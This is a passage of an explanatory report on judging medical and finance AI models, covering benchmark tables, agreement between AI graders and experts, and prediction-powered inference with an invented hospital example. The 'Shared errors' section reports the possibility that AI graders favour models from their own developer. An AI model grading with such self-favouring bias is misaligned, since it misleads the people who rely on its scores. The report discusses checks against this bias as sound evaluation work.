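The physicians' lower score is not due to haste, and the choice of cases worked against OpenAI's models. But writing a reply in a chat window is a small part of a doctor's job, and nobody in the test could examine a patient. The models' abilities are also uneven. The InclusionMed researchers sorted the cases by the skill each required and compared the ten models that did best across their five tests.

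| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | Median of ten models | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with patients | 82.0 | 69.1 | 51.3 |
| Medical understanding | 63.7 | 60.5 | 47.6 |
| Clinical decisions | 63.6 | 55.5 | 41.9 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 48.8 | 21.0 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 47.0 | 27.6 |

Some rows are based on few cases, since all five tests together had only 32 tasks on communication and 34 on calculation. Still, all ten models were better at communicating than at deciding, so a reader who judges them by how clearly they write will overrate their decisions.

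The models did worse when they had to act. In PhysicianBench, another of the five tests, a model looks up results, places orders and writes notes in a simulated record system. It passes a case only if it gets every step right. GPT-6 Astra passed 46 of 100 cases, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 62.

Other results from 2026 are also mixed. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool, reportedly got the first perfect score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Microsoft says its diagnosis tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). But a Google health agent that outperformed the company's general model had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries (Diaz, 2026,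 *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*). Specialised medical training may not solve this, because a study in *Nature Medicine* found that general models did better than dedicated medical tools (The Jerusalem Post, *A surprise in the AI world*).

### Criteria from finance professionals

Finance has a similar test, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), for which the data company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals in finance and law. Those in finance needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 600 finance tasks, many based on questions from their own clients, and 10,264 criteria for marking the answers. A second expert agreed with 93.9% of the criteria across both fields.

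Akyürek and colleagues then had two experts and several models grade the same answers to 101 tasks. The next table compares their results with those for HealthBench. The Japanese team's row covers 52 cases from the original English HealthBench.

| Test | Grader | Macro F1, grader against experts | Macro F1, expert against expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.672 |
| HealthBench | Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |
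| HealthBench, 52 cases | Graders in *JHealthBench-L* | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |
| PRBench, finance and law | GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| PRBench, finance and law | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.813 |

Experts and models both agreed more in finance and law, perhaps because Scale AI's criteria were specific to each task and had to be simple enough for most readers to mark the same way. The graders did about as well as a second expert in three of the five rows, but fell short with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and on the 52 cases. A team therefore cannot assume that its grader is good because another team's was.

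Changing the grader can also change a model's scores. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B graded more harshly than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's general criteria and more leniently on criteria specific to one conversation. *MeditronFO* concluded that no single adjustment would make the two sets of scores comparable.

On the hardest 300 finance tasks, the best model in November 2025 scored only 0.39, though newer models have probably improved on that. The tested models often reached a correct conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which a bank's model reviewer could not accept in a credit analysis because the reviewer has to check the reasoning. Missing facts were not the main problem, since web search lowered GPT-5's score from 0.394 to 0.382 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.266 to 0.207. The scores fell mainly because the models relied on what they found instead of putting together a coherent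 answer.

### Correcting many model labels with a few expert ones

A team doesn't have to choose between trusting the model and paying experts to label everything. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the dilemma: a small set of expert labels gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, and a large set of model labels gives a precise but biased one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them. The estimate is the average model label plus the average correction that experts make:

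$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the model's label, *N* is the number of items that only the model has labelled, *n* is the number that experts have labelled too, and *y* is the expert's label. If the two sets are separate random samples, the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

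With expert labels alone, the variance would be Var(*y*)/*n*. Model labels are easy to produce, so *N* can be large and the first term almost disappears. The number of expert labels needed then depends on how much smaller Var(*y* − *f*), the variance of the model's errors, is than Var(*y*), the variance of the experts' labels.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to write discharge summaries and wants to know what share leave out something important. In this invented example, the true share is 20%, and the hospital wants to estimate it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. If it relies on physicians alone, they need to label 683 summaries, which takes about 57 hours at five minutes each.

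Now a model labels 20,000 summaries and flags 3,800, or 19%. Physicians check a further 221, which the model has also labelled. They find seven omissions that the model missed and clear four summaries that it wrongly flagged. The correction adds (7 − 4)/221, or 1.4 percentage points, to the model's 19%, so the estimate is 20.4%. Because the model disagrees with physicians on only 5% of summaries, 221 physician labels give the precision the hospital wanted, and the physicians spend 18 hours instead of 57.

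A poor model doesn't reduce the number of physician labels needed. Suppose it misses half of the omissions and raises as many false alarms, and so disagrees with physicians on 20% of summaries. Its estimate of the overall omission rate is exactly right, but the hospital doesn't know that, and the corrections vary so much that the hospital would need 884 labels, more than without the model. A later version of the method, PPI++, prevents this. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), it adjusts how much the predictions contribute. It multiplies every model label in the formula by a number, which would be about 0.36 for the poor model here and about 0.85 for the good one.

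| Share of summaries where the model disagrees with physicians | Physician labels, basic method | Physician labels, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 683 | 683 |
| 5% | 221 | 205 |
| 10% | 442 | 366 |
| 20% | 884 | 590 |

If the model and the experts pass the same share of answers, PPI++ saves a fraction of expert labels roughly equal to the square of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 to 1. HealthBench's physicians often disagree, so a grader that agreed with them as often as they agree with one another would have a kappa of about 0.36. By this rough estimate, it would save only about 13% of the labels, and physicians would still have to provide the rest. On PRBench, GPT-4.1's kappa was 0.605, which would save about 37%.

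However, the method treats the expert's label as the truth. The saving on HealthBench is low partly because the physicians were inconsistent. A hospital that used the majority view of three physicians might find the model closer to that view, but it would need three times as many marks per case.

The experts have to review a random sample, which is easy to get wrong in practice. A team that sends its physicians only the cases that were difficult for the model will get a misleading correction unless it uses a version of the method designed for such samples. The method also corrects only the average. The hospital in the example learns that about 20% of its summaries have omissions, but of every 100 summaries, the good model still passes three that have omissions.

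### Local knowledge

Unlike exam questions, patients' questions often leave out information needed to answer them, and a good doctor asks for it. On HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten leading models did worst on the criteria about gathering and clarifying information. Models also lack information that nobody has written down, such as which ward at one hospital sends its notes late, or that a branch manager lent only to garden centres she knew. Most tests would not reveal this gap. In the InclusionMed collection, 318 of the 338 tasks with an identifiable location were set in the United States.

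People can write such knowledge into the model's instructions, which worked for the Texas hospital whose local identifiers a language model had missed in clinical notes. But MYCIN's builders found that physicians could not always state what they knew, and a hospital cannot list the gaps it hasn't noticed. Having physicians label a random sample also helps here, because each time a physician overrules the model, someone can ask why and add the answer to the instructions. The physician also needs to see the patient's file. The physicians who graded HealthBench had only the conversation, and they disagreed most when it was missing information.

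### Shared errors

A grader may miss a mistake it would have made itself. The official grader for HealthBench Professional is GPT-5.4, the model that scored highest when OpenAI launched the test. The InclusionMed paper measures reasoning with that test and a test of difficult diagnoses, which GPT-6.1 Sol marked. Two OpenAI models led this reasoning group, with 58.7 and 58.3. In the group that measured agents' actions, where programs check much of the work, the same two models scored 36.1 and 35.4, about ten points behind the leader. OpenAI's models may be better at reasoning than at acting, but the scores do not rule out that the graders favoured them.

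Researchers have begun to check for AI graders that favor their own style. *JHealthBench-L* reports a second grader's ranking whenever the main grader and the model under test come from the same developer, and *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) compares three graders with one another. These checks are weaker against errors that many models have learned from the same medical texts, because all the graders will agree on the wrong answer. Only a person or a later result, such as a biopsy, can reveal those errors, and the expert correction in prediction-powered inference then removes their effect from the average. Experts should label their sample before seeing the model's answers, because clinicians often go along with a wrong answer.

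### Private data and qualified people

Rules against sending patient notes to an outside company's model are becoming less of an obstacle. Gemma-4-31B, which came close to GPT-4.1 as a grader, is an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, and *EvidenceAgentBench* uses only graders of this kind. In December 2026 Google released MedGemma 2, an open model trained to read health records (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*). Hospitals can also use an outside service under contract. OpenAI offers clinicians an agreement that covers protected health information, and says that organisations can also keep audit logs (*Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams*, 2026). Such a contract does not override a research dataset's ban on sharing. A hospital that runs its own model still needs people who can set it up and check it on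 local notes.

The law also requires a qualified person for some tasks, however capable a model is. Examples are HIPAA's expert route, the product reviews of notified bodies and the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act. A high test score doesn't meet these requirements or show that a product works. In a 2026 discussion paper quoted in *EvidenceAgentBench*, the FDA proposes testing a medical device as its users will have it, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

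These rules mostly specify who is responsible for a judgement and leave open how that person reaches it. A qualified reviewer could have a model label 20,000 summaries, check a random 221 and sign for the result. The reviewer would then know more about the system than after reading 221 summaries alone, but could also sign without checking any. A regulator can guard against this by asking for the reviewer's own labels and how often they differed from the model's.
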